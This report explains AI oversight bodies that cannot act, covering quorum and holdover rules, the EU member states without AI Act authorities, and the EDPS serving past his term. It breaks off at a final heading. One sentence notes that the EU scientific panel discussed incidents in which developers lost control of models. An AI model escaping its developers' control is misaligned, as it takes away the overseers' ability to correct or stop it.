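# Default rules and interim powers when independent AI oversight bodies cannot be constituted

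## What it takes for an oversight body to act, and what can happen when it cannot

Governments and companies create oversight bodies to monitor activities that could harm people. Such a body may license an activity, inspect it, test its products, hear complaints or only give advice. It may also formally exist but be unable to do any of this because it has no members or too few. Regulators of labour relations, energy and consumer finance have had this problem for decades, and bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) now have it too.

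Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was an early AI case. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, then Google's senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer, announced eight outside members who would meet four times that year (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). He wanted the council to consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council on 30 March, and on 1 April employees circulated a petition against council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments on transgender people and immigration (Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*). Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology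 Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*.

On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported that it had never met. Seven of the eight members had not resigned, and one of them, Joanna Bryson, publicly attacked the decision, according to the BBC's *Google's ethics board shut down*. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but it did not name a successor or reassign the council's task. Because the council was only advisory, no Google project had to wait for its approval.

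### What a body needs

The council had no agreed list of members, and it had other gaps too. According to a commentary in Fortune (2022), Google expected the members to work unpaid and left unclear which projects they would monitor, to whom they would report and which executives would act on their recommendations. The paper *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists the choices that a founder has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. Much the same choices have to be made for a public body.

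An oversight body needs a legal basis, meaning a statute, treaty or charter that creates it and gives it powers. Google's council was based on a company announcement, and the company ended it by adding a note to the same web page. The US Election Assistance Commission, which helps states and localities run elections, has a firmer basis in a 2002 statute, but Congress allowed it to make regulations on only two narrow matters related to voter registration.

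An oversight body also needs people in office. A body is *constituted* when it has enough validly appointed members, or a validly appointed head, to use its legal powers. An agency with a single head needs only one appointment. A commission with several members needs a *quorum*, the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) compared the rules of 76 US federal commissions. They explain that at common law, a majority of the members makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a commission of five, three must attend, and if only three do, two can carry a decision. In a post for the law blog Notice & Comment, Bednar and Phillips attribute the quorum requirement to the principle that a minority should not rule the whole. The requirement also means that a commission cannot act when enough seats are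 empty.

An oversight body's ability to act depends heavily on whether its quorum rule counts all seats or only the filled ones. The US Federal Trade Commission once needed three of its five members. After frequent recusals by its chair, it changed its own rule in 2005 to a majority of the members in office who have not recused themselves. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rule requires three members, or however many are in office if there are fewer, so in theory the one member it had left in 2025 could act alone. Almost half of the commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied have no quorum or voting rule in their founding statutes, and many of these adopted flexible rules of their own. Bednar and Phillips argue that such rules defeat the group deliberation Congress wanted, and that courts should apply the common-law majority instead. That would protect deliberation, but it would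 also leave more commissions unable to act until somebody filled the seats or Congress changed the law.

Voting rules can be stricter than the quorum. The Election Assistance Commission has four seats and needs three approvals for any action its statute authorises. With one seat empty, each of the remaining three commissioners can block a decision.

Finally, an oversight body needs staff and money, because its members rely on employees to inspect and test. A commission without a quorum usually keeps its employees, sometimes hundreds of them, and they can continue any work that doesn't require a vote.

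### How a gap opens, and who can open it

An oversight body can be unable to act because its seats were never filled, its members' terms expired, or its members resigned or were removed. Bednar and Phillips list 15 US commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and 7 October 2025. They give removal as the immediate cause in eight cases, resignation in three, expired terms in three and seats never filled in one.

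The National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, a body for insurance agents, has never filled the seats on its board. President Obama nominated ten of its 13 directors, but a Senate committee did not act on the nominations before the session of Congress ended, and neither President Trump in his first term nor President Biden nominated anyone. Similarly, some EU member states have not named the national authorities that the EU's AI Act requires. The Internal Revenue Service Oversight Board, which was meant to supervise the US tax agency, has had no quorum for more than a decade because its members' terms expired.

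Removal of members has become the most common reason that oversight bodies in the United States cannot act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost members this way in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes how removals emptied the Election Assistance Commission. One commissioner had resigned in April 2026. On 9 July, according to media reports, the president's office dismissed two of the remaining three by email and permitted the third to resign. Many US commissioners have had *removal protection*, a rule that they may be dismissed only for a stated cause. The White House justified the July dismissals by citing *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 on the president's authority to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission.

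Those who appoint members cannot control when they resign. Four of the five members of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission left within months in 2025, two of them for academia and one for a lobbying job. Members can also threaten to leave as a tactic. During the first Trump administration, there were rumours that the only Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission would resign to obstruct the repeal of its net-neutrality rules.

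These causes often combine. The three-member Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, lost its quorum in March 2025. Bednar and Phillips class this as a removal because President Trump had dismissed one member. But another member had retired when his term ended in February, although the statute allowed him to stay for another year. If either had remained, the board could have kept deciding cases.

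The appointment rule determines who can keep a seat empty. Where one appointer decides alone, as at Google, only that appointer can fill a seat or leave it empty. Where two must agree, either can block an appointment. US presidents nominate most commissioners and the Senate confirms them, and the insurance board stayed empty at first because the Senate did not act, and later because presidents did not. The governments of the World Trade Organization choose the members of its appeals tribunal by consensus, so any one government can hold up every appointment.

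The rules for removing commissioners can differ from the rules for appointing them. If a president can dismiss commissioners alone but needs the Senate's approval to replace them, vacancies created in a day may take years to fill. For the Election Assistance Commission, party leaders in both houses of Congress also recommend candidates. That commission had no quorum from December 2010 to January 2015 and from March 2018 to February 2019, and it lost its quorum for a third time in July 2026.

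### Ways of keeping the powers in use

A *holdover* rule lets a member stay in office after their term ends, until a successor arrives or a time limit passes. Members of the Election Assistance Commission may stay until a successor takes office, while members of the Merit Systems Protection Board may stay for up to one year. The rule only helps when a term has expired and the member is willing to stay. Members of the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign-finance law, may also stay after their six-year terms, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the commission has had too few members to act during four periods since 2008.

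An *acting official* carries out the duties of a vacant post without a permanent appointment to it. In the United States, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act allows the president to choose an acting head for many agencies, but with few exceptions it does not cover members of commissions. Other statutes, or a delegation within the agency, may authorize someone to act. Presidents have at times also claimed an inherent power to name acting officers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the courts that had considered the merits of that claim had so far rejected it, though appeals continued. Acting appointments can be fast where they are possible. The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, lost its quorum when terms expired on 20 January 2025 and regained it through acting appointments on 28 February.

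*Delegation* is a decision by a body, taken while it still has a quorum, that lets staff or a smaller group use some of its powers. It may even allow one remaining member to continue the body's work, as at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. President Trump removed three of its five members in May 2025. Congress had provided that two remaining members could form a quorum for six months, but one of the two then resigned. The National Law Review expected the work to continue under a single commissioner because Congress had also given the commission the power to delegate. Other bodies delegate less. In 2015 the Election Assistance Commission settled who would succeed its executive director if there were no commissioners, but it reserved policymaking to the commissioners. Past gaps in its membership delayed both updates to its voting-system guidelines and accreditation of the laboratories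 that test voting systems against them. A body that accredits testers of AI models would face the same problem if it reserved that power to its members.

Legislators can also arrange for *interim powers*, which another person or body may use until the intended body is constituted. The simplest way is to name the interim holder in advance. For example, when Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it allowed the Treasury Secretary to use some of the bureau's powers until the bureau had a director.

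A substitute body is a different institution that takes over the task. Several governments created one for trade disputes by agreeing to send appeals to arbitrators while the World Trade Organization's tribunal could not sit. Without such an agreement, or a law that allows the substitution, even a willing substitute may be unavailable. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases. Federal courts could have heard the employees' cases instead, but in 2021 an appeals court insisted that employees go through the board first, and described the missing quorum as a "temporary circumstance". Bednar and Phillips want courts to relax that requirement when a commission's inaction blocks judicial review.

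### What companies may do in the meantime

All these remedies concern who holds the powers. A separate rule, the *default rule*, determines what the regulated companies may do during the gap. It sets out in law whether an activity may go ahead if the body makes no decision. A *permissive default* allows the activity, and a *prohibitive default* forbids it.

Two US bodies show how the loss of a quorum can block an activity or let it continue. When the Federal Communications Commission lost its quorum in June 2025, the trade press expected approvals of larger mergers to wait, and a merger that needs approval cannot lawfully proceed without it. When the Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum, federal agencies kept dismissing employees, who then waited for a hearing. The results differed because the law requires approval before such a merger but provides for a hearing after a dismissal,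 not because of any clause about vacancies. Drafters who choose whether an AI regulator can license models or only investigate them after release therefore also decide what happens when the regulator cannot act, even if they never consider vacancies.

A *self-executing duty* binds companies without any prior decision by a regulator. For example, a law might require every AI developer to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days. The duty still applies when the regulator cannot act, but it may go unenforced. When the Federal Election Commission has no quorum, campaign-finance law still binds political committees, but the commission cannot vote to cite a committee for breaking it.

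Whether anyone can exercise an office's powers is a separate question from whether companies need permission to proceed. An acting official may hold every power of the office while the law lets companies proceed without asking, or a company may need a permission that nobody has the authority to grant. Which default is better depends on what is at stake in the field.

For bodies that evaluate AI models, even a short gap can be long compared with the life of the model they were meant to test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. It counted 17 successive leading models from February 2024 through June 2026. They held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, though some lost it by differences too small to be statistically significant. At that pace, the lead would change three or four times during a six-month gap like the one the Federal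 Election Commission had in 2008.

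## The EU AI Act and the member states without an AI authority

Some EU member states still have no AI regulator, more than a year after the law required one. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring tools and border-control software. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises those models through its AI Office. The member states supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished products, and Article 70 gave them until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible. In November 2026, 16 of the 27 states had not finished naming them.

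### What Article 70 required

Each state had to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority.

A notifying authority designates independent organisations, which the Act calls notified bodies, to assess AI systems before they go on sale. It does not assess systems itself, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. It can request documents, evaluate a system, order corrections and impose fines. One market surveillance authority in each state also acts as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states.

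Article 70 requires national AI authorities to be independent and to have enough money, staff and equipment, but it lets states choose the structure, so a state could comply without creating a new body. According to the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland divided the work among existing regulators, including its energy and medicines agencies.

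Many of the missing authorities already exist as organisations, with a head and employees. They lack only a legal act giving them powers under the AI Act, whereas the US commissions that have lost their quorum lack members. Belgium's coalition agreement points to the national post and telecoms regulator as the main market surveillance authority. Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator has run a service desk to help with the AI Act, but in June 2026 it could not yet enforce the Act.

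### What the counts measure

Three published counts from 2026 each measure something different. Marcelin reported that the Commission's list of single points of contact had eight of a possible 27 entries in March. This count covers states with a contact on the list, which is not quite the same as states that had given an authority its powers.

In its count of 17 June, based on national laws, drafts and announcements, the Future of Life Institute found nine states with both authorities, 12 with partial arrangements and six with neither. The partial group included both Spain, which had had an AI supervisory agency since 2023 and lacked only a notifying authority, and Latvia, where a ministry had merely published a report suggesting candidates. Germany, France, Spain and Poland, four of the EU's five most populous states, were all in this group.

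Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority as of November, according to a Politico count reported by the Greek news site ot.gr. Ten other governments had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal adoption. The Commission confirmed these figures.

By subtraction, 11 states had finished designating their authorities by November, two more than in June, but the two counts may not be comparable. In June the Future of Life Institute listed Hungary as complete, because a 2025 government decree had made the minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority and the national accreditation body the notifying authority. In November the Commission nevertheless counted Hungary among the six states with no authority. It may have applied a stricter test, or the Hungarian arrangement may have changed. Estonia and Greece went from having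 no authority in June to having at least a provisional one in November.

### Why so many states were late

Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, blamed a shortage of money and experts. "Most member states are almost broke," he told a conference in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. He added that governments were losing AI specialists to companies that could pay far more. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* blames the Act for demanding that every authority have in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Small countries would struggle to find people with this expertise, since even EU institutions report difficulty doing so.

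These shortages explain why an authority might be weak, but they don't fully explain why a state would fail to name one. Four small states, Malta, Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia, had finished naming their authorities by June 2026. They gave the work to existing bodies.

National lawmaking probably explains more of the delay. Germany's cabinet adopted its draft law on 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline, and both chambers of parliament still had to pass it. Poland chose to create a new commission, and its lower house approved the bill on 11 June 2026. The Netherlands published a draft in April 2026 that would share the work among ten sectoral authorities. By contrast, all 27 states have identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act, mostly because they only had to list institutions that already had a mandate.

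Uncertainty about the timetable may also have given governments less reason to hurry. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reported that several capitals considered the schedule unrealistic because core technical standards were still in draft. In June 2025 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not rule out postponing parts of the Act. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reported that 31 digital rights organisations complained in September that the Commission's unresponsiveness was making national governments hesitate. There is no direct evidence that any government delayed on purpose.

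### Ireland's office and its stand-in

Ireland shows how a state can open its central AI office late without leaving its powers unused. On 29 July 2025, four days before the deadline, the government designated existing regulators by statutory instrument, including the central bank and the data protection commission. Ireland was one of the first six states to designate authorities, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*. In September the government announced five more authorities, which required amending the instrument.

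The government also wanted a National AI Office to coordinate these regulators, lend them technical experts and host a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. The office needed an act of parliament because it was to be an independent statutory body. Ireland did not set up the office and its board until July and August 2026, about a year after the Article 70 deadline.

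Until then, the minister for enterprise acted as the single point of contact and coordinated the regulators, in effect holding interim powers that were to pass to the office once it existed. The delay postponed the shared pool of experts, but the sectoral regulators had their legal powers from the start. Poland's plan gave the market surveillance role to a commission that did not yet exist, so a delay to the bill also delayed the powers.

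The drawback of using a minister as the interim authority is that Article 70 requires independence, and a minister belongs to the government. This matters more when the authority is deciding whether to fine a public body than when it is relaying messages between regulators.

### A complaint in a state without an authority

Suppose an office worker in Austria learns that her employer uses software to infer employees' emotions from their faces during video calls. A small Austrian company developed the software and also sells it in Denmark. Article 5 of the AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

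The ban binds both companies even though Austria has no AI authority. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so its bans apply directly, without action by a national authority. The first bans took effect in February 2025.

Enforcement is much harder. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority, but Austria has none to receive the complaint, investigate it or order the software off the market. Article 99 allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but leaves each state to set the detailed penalty rules and decide who applies them. A state may let courts impose the fines, but a court would still need national rules and somebody entitled to bring the case. If Austria names an authority later, that authority could order the practice to stop. Its power to fine the companies for what they did earlier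 would depend on the penalty rules in force at the time.

The worker could also complain to the European Commission, which has one tool for reporting alleged breaches of the Act and another for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But the AI Office's remit covers a small company's emotion-recognition software only if that company, or another firm in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Even then, the AI Office could act against the developer but not the employer, which is a separate business and remains under national supervision. A national authority can refer a case to the AI Office through its state's single point of contact, and the AI Office must reply within four months. Austria cannot use this procedure until it has a single point of contact.

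Other Austrian authorities could deal with parts of the problem. The data protection authority can investigate how the employer handles images of its employees and fine it under data protection law, but a practice might pass or fail those rules for reasons unrelated to Article 5. The Commission also lists 19 Austrian bodies as authorities that protect fundamental rights. Article 77 helps such bodies obtain documents about high-risk AI systems, but the 2026 amendments to the Act direct their requests to the market surveillance authority, which Austria does not have. These bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

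The worker could sue her employer in a national court under employment, privacy or data protection law. She could also argue that the court should apply the ban in Article 5 directly. In *Muñoz v Frumar* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice held that a fruit trader must be able to enforce an EU regulation's quality standards against a competitor in a civil court. That judgment supports her argument, but it concerned competing traders, and the AI Act does not expressly give individuals a right to damages. She might also claim compensation from Austria for ignoring Article 70, but she would have to show that the article was meant to give her rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it caused her loss. All of these cases would take time and money, whereas a complaint to a regulator is usually free.

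Certification bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, cannot replace the authority either. They check certain high-risk systems before sale, at the developer's request. They cannot investigate complaints or impose fines, and their certification cannot make a banned practice legal.

The Danish Agency for Digital Government may be the most useful substitute. The software is also on sale in Denmark, so the agency could investigate it there and order the developer to correct or withdraw it. Under Article 79, the developer must then take corrective action for every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The agency must tell the Commission and the other states about any restriction it imposes. In a case about a banned practice, the measure counts as justified if nobody objects within 30 days, and the other national authorities must then act on it too. The Austrian worker would benefit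 if the developer obeyed, but the agency could not inspect her employer's offices in Vienna. If the developer sold only in Austria, no foreign authority would have a reason to open a case.

A missing authority creates a further problem when the state is the suspected offender, because the government decides whether a regulator exists to hear complaints about its own public authorities. The 31 digital rights organisations singled out a Hungarian law that allows the use of facial recognition to monitor Pride events, which legal experts consider a banned use under the AI Act.

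### Legal action against late governments

The Commission can begin infringement proceedings against a state that breaks EU law. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion and then take the state to the Court of Justice. In November 2026, ot.gr reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, had written to the Commission asking it to begin proceedings over the missing AI authorities.

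A close precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which required each state to name a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024. The Commission sent its first letters to six states that April, and in May 2025 it referred Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court. Four of those five had named a coordinator but had not given it the powers it needed. If the Commission applies the same approach to the AI Act, the ten governments with only provisional AI authorities could also face proceedings.

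The Commission decides how quickly to act, and its pace varies greatly. Under the Digital Services Act, it took about two months to send the first letters and almost 15 months to go to court. About 15 months had passed since the AI Act deadline when Lagodinsky's request became public. The Commission moved even more slowly on the EU's deforestation law, which required states to name authorities by 30 December 2023. It sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland only on 19 November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Lawmakers had meanwhile postponed that law's main duties, which may have made the missing authorities seem less urgent. Bulgaria received a letter even though it had designated authorities for every commodity except rubber.

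If the Commission won an infringement case, the Court could declare that the state had broken EU law, but it could not appoint a regulator or give the missing powers to anyone else. The Court can impose a financial penalty in its first judgment only when a state has failed to report how it implemented a directive. Because the AI Act is a regulation, the Commission would have to win one case and then, if the state did not comply, bring another to seek a penalty. Infringement proceedings put pressure on governments, but they cannot help a person who needs a complaint investigated this year.

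### Powers the AI Office already has

The Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, require changes and impose fines. Model developers therefore face a working regulator wherever they sell in the EU, including in member states without a national AI authority.

That regulator has a small staff for its task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 employees when the powers took effect. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* put the whole AI Office at around 145 people and cited the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35 worked on the most capable models. Supervising those models properly would probably take more than 150 people, and EU pay scales make it hard to compete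 with AI companies for staff. The AI Office could not easily take over the work of 16 national authorities too.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, nevertheless adds to the AI Office's work. It gives the office exclusive supervision of many AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. This supervision also covers AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, particularly where a specialised regulator already oversees the sector, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU institutions' own systems.

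The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, with extra procedural safeguards for companies. The Commission also becomes responsible for assessing those systems before sale where the law requires an outside assessment. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

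With these changes, fewer AI systems go unsupervised when a member state has no authority. A chatbot from a large model developer now falls under the AI Office even in Austria. However, the transfer depends on who made the system, not on whether a state has a working authority. National authorities remain responsible for supervising a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model, and most of the employers, banks and public agencies that use AI. The amended Act has no general clause that lets the Commission take over when a state names no authority.

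The Act does have narrower defaults that name an existing body in advance. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, Article 74 makes the existing product regulator the market surveillance authority unless the state chooses another. It does much the same for high-risk AI in banks, giving the role to the financial supervisor. The 2026 amendments added a similar rule for certification. When an organisation applies jointly for designation under the AI Act and a product law, the notifying authority under the product law now handles the application unless the state names a different one.

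The amendments also allow notified bodies that already certify products to assess AI systems in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months. Counting from 27 July 2026, that permission expires in late January 2028. It will help companies that certify early, but it ends about six months before the high-risk rules for such products start on 2 August 2028 and make certification compulsory. Notified bodies that want to continue after it expires will need a full designation.

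### Waiting for readiness or setting a date

The same amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were mostly due to apply on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would have tied their start to the readiness of technical standards and other compliance tools. Once the Commission had decided that these were available, companies would have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Without such a decision, the rules would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

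Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the Commission's decision and kept those final dates. The main practical difference is that the rules can no longer start earlier, even if the standards are ready.

A readiness trigger has a reasonable justification. Companies need technical standards to know what the law's general requirements mean for their products, and a date chosen years ahead can arrive before the standards do, as had just happened with August 2026. A trigger would also have let the rules start sooner if the work went well. But it would have made the start depend on a Commission decision that companies could not predict, and given anyone who wanted a delay a reason to slow the standards down.

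Fixed dates let companies plan. In December 2025, while the amendments were still under negotiation, companies were pausing their compliance work because it might be wasted, according to Cooley's *'Pure Regulatory Chaos'* (2025). The uncertainty was more about the amendments than about the trigger itself, but a trigger could have prolonged the same kind of uncertainty. However, lawmakers can move a fixed date again if the standards or the authorities are late. They moved this one about two months ahead of time, counting from Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026.

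The trigger depended on compliance tools, not on whether states had named regulators, so it would not have solved the problem of missing authorities. Yet the European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for the postponement. Governments that had missed their own deadline thus helped delay the rules they were supposed to enforce, including in states that had met it. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates, companies may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as its design stays the same. A longer postponement therefore leaves more systems outside the rules even after the rules begin to apply.

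For now, the missing authorities matter most for the banned practices and for the transparency duties that began in August 2026, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. From December 2027 they will also matter for high-risk systems. Most developers of systems for uses such as hiring will assess their own products and can start selling them without an authority's approval. Under this permissive default, a member state without a market surveillance authority has nobody to check the developer's assessment afterwards. Some biometric systems and regulated products will need a certificate before they can be sold, which is a prohibitive default. The developer can get that certificate from a notified body in another member state, so a missing notifying authority at home need not block the sale.

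### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission published the rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications for 60 places that June. It appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, and its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. At a special meeting on 9 October, the panel discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and advances in AI systems that improve themselves.

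The panel's strongest power is to alert the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must give reasons. The Commission can then request information from the developer, evaluate the model and ask for measures to reduce the risk. It can also then classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents. Separately, a third of the members can authorise a request that the Commission obtain information from a developer.

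Without members, the panel could not have issued any alert. The Commission would still have kept its powers to classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative and to investigate without an alert. But until June 2026, the EU lacked a group of outside experts who could formally alert the Commission to a danger that its own staff had missed or preferred not to act on. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so this gap lasted ten months. It probably did little damage, since the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

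A longer gap could open in mid-2028, when the renewable 24-month terms of all 60 panel members end together, if the Commission has not renewed or replaced them by then.

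## The European Data Protection Supervisor, in office after his term

While 16 member states were still completing their AI authorities, the EU's own institutions already had one, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). It checks how EU bodies handle personal data and, under the AI Act, supervises the AI systems they use. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, a former head of Poland's data protection office, has led it since 2019. His term ended on 5 December 2024. Two years later, the European Parliament and the Council had neither reappointed nor replaced him, and he remained in office under a holdover rule with no time limit.

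### The office and its AI powers

The EDPS dates from 2004 and oversees nearly 80 EU bodies, including the police agency Europol. It investigates complaints, audits institutions and can order them to change how they use personal data. It cannot fine technology companies for privacy breaches, which is the job of national authorities, as Kroet (2025) explains in *Six months without a new EU privacy chief*. Much of its influence comes from its advice on draft EU laws.

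Under the AI Act, the EDPS is the market surveillance authority for EU institutions. An EU official whose employer used software to read her emotions could complain to it, whereas the Austrian office worker has no AI authority to complain to. The EDPS can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice. It is also a notified body, so once the high-risk rules apply, some biometric systems will need its certificate before an EU institution may use them. A vacancy at its head could therefore block new systems as well as leave complaints unanswered.

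Article 53 of Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, governs the Supervisor's appointment. The Commission publishes a call for candidates and draws up a public list of at least three people whose independence is "beyond doubt". Parliament and the Council then appoint one of them "by common accord" for five years, renewable once. Either institution can therefore block an appointment, but they can choose only from the Commission's list.

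The same article contains the holdover clause. A Supervisor whose term expires, or who resigns, stays in office until he is replaced. He needs no request or approval to stay, and the clause sets no time limit, whereas some US boards allow only one year. The EDPS therefore remained legally constituted, with a validly appointed head who held all the powers of the office, even though the news service Agence Europe described the post in August 2025 as vacant since the previous December (Stieffatre, in *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into process of appointing European Data Protection Supervisor*).

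### Two years without an agreement

The selection was already late when the term ended. Parliament was due to hear the candidates before 5 December 2024, but the Commission had been slow to approve its shortlist and the hearings moved to January.

On 16 January 2025, Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee ranked the four candidates in a secret ballot. Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official with 12 years in data protection management, received 32 votes. François Pellegrini, a professor of informatics, received 30, Wiewiórowski 26 and Anna Pouliou 11, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. The next day the member states' ambassadors ranked Wiewiórowski first. They asked their colleagues from Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland to negotiate with Parliament, as Table.Media reported in *EDPS* (2025). They ranked Gencarelli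 second, according to Eunews.

A joint working group met twice in March without result. Both sides voted again on 7 and 8 April and again chose different candidates (Stieffatre, in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*). Their last known meeting took place early that summer.

Some privacy experts objected to Gencarelli because he came from the Commission, the institution that the EDPS most needs to watch. In March a think tank and a group of academics wrote to the presidents of Parliament and the Commission that appointing him would violate the office's independence. On 30 June Maria Farrell, Douwe Korff and Ian Brown complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They wanted current Commission employees excluded from the post, and they accused the Commission of hiding its selection criteria and the names of the selection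 committee, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission accused of rigging data watchdog appointment*. Gencarelli had told members of Parliament in January that people can hold different roles in a career and be loyal to each. The Commission replied that it had followed its usual rules for senior posts and found no conflict of interest.

On 28 August the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's failure to answer a letter about the possible conflict of interest. She did not rule on the broader dispute. The Commission had until 12 September to reply or at least say when it would, as Kroet reported in *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission's silence on EU privacy chief*.

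Denmark, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2025, tried to settle the selection of the supervisor before handing over to Cyprus. In late November it had about a month left and no meeting with Parliament scheduled (Kroet, 2025, *Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end*). The Commission pointed out that the law sets no deadline for the selection.

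In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) still described the procedure as "ongoing". That month Wiewiórowski presented his annual report to the committee that had ranked him third, and in the printed speech he refers to "yet another year of this prolonged term". On 1 July Gencarelli became a principal adviser in the Commission's justice department, according to The Brussels Times. The move may mean he no longer expected to become Supervisor, but there was no report that he had withdrawn. On 3 December 2026 the EDPS website still named Wiewiórowski as Supervisor. No further vote had become public since April 2025, and Ireland, the last of the Council's three negotiators, had less than a month left in its Council presidency.

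### What the holdover has kept going

Wiewiórowski kept every power of his office, so the EDPS could continue to make binding decisions. In *Decision 55/2025 of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2025), it used its corrective powers against the European Defence Agency. The agency had dismissed its data protection officer, the employee who monitors its compliance, without the prior EDPS consent that the law requires. In January 2026 the EDPS adopted binding rules on how every EU institution must seek that consent, according to PPC Land (2026).

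An institution that wanted to overturn such a decision could argue that the Supervisor's authority had expired with his term, but the argument looks weak because the regulation itself keeps him in office. In a similar German case, the data protection commissioner of Saxony-Anhalt stayed on from March 2017 to the end of 2020 under a clause that, like the EU's, had no time limit. In the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's *Unabhängigkeit des Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (2022), the state parliament's legal advisers concluded that his acts could not be challenged on the ground that his term had ended. They wrote that lawmakers had surely not intended a holdover of almost four years, but that parliament had remained free to elect somebody else at any time. Their opinion does not bind any court and concerned a different EU law, but the same reasoning fits the EDPS, because the European Parliament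 and the Council can end the holdover whenever they agree.

The office also kept working and adding staff. The EDPS set up an AI Unit and in February 2026 was seeking a senior data scientist for it. A month later it advertised for three legal officers in its enforcement unit (EDPS, 2026). The AI Unit asked EU institutions about the high-risk systems they use, and found that they rarely build their own tools and increasingly rely on ready-made products and generative AI. Fifteen institutions applied to take part in its pilot regulatory sandbox. An acting official with narrower powers might have postponed much of this, leaving the EDPS less prepared when its AI duties began.

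### Did enforcement change?

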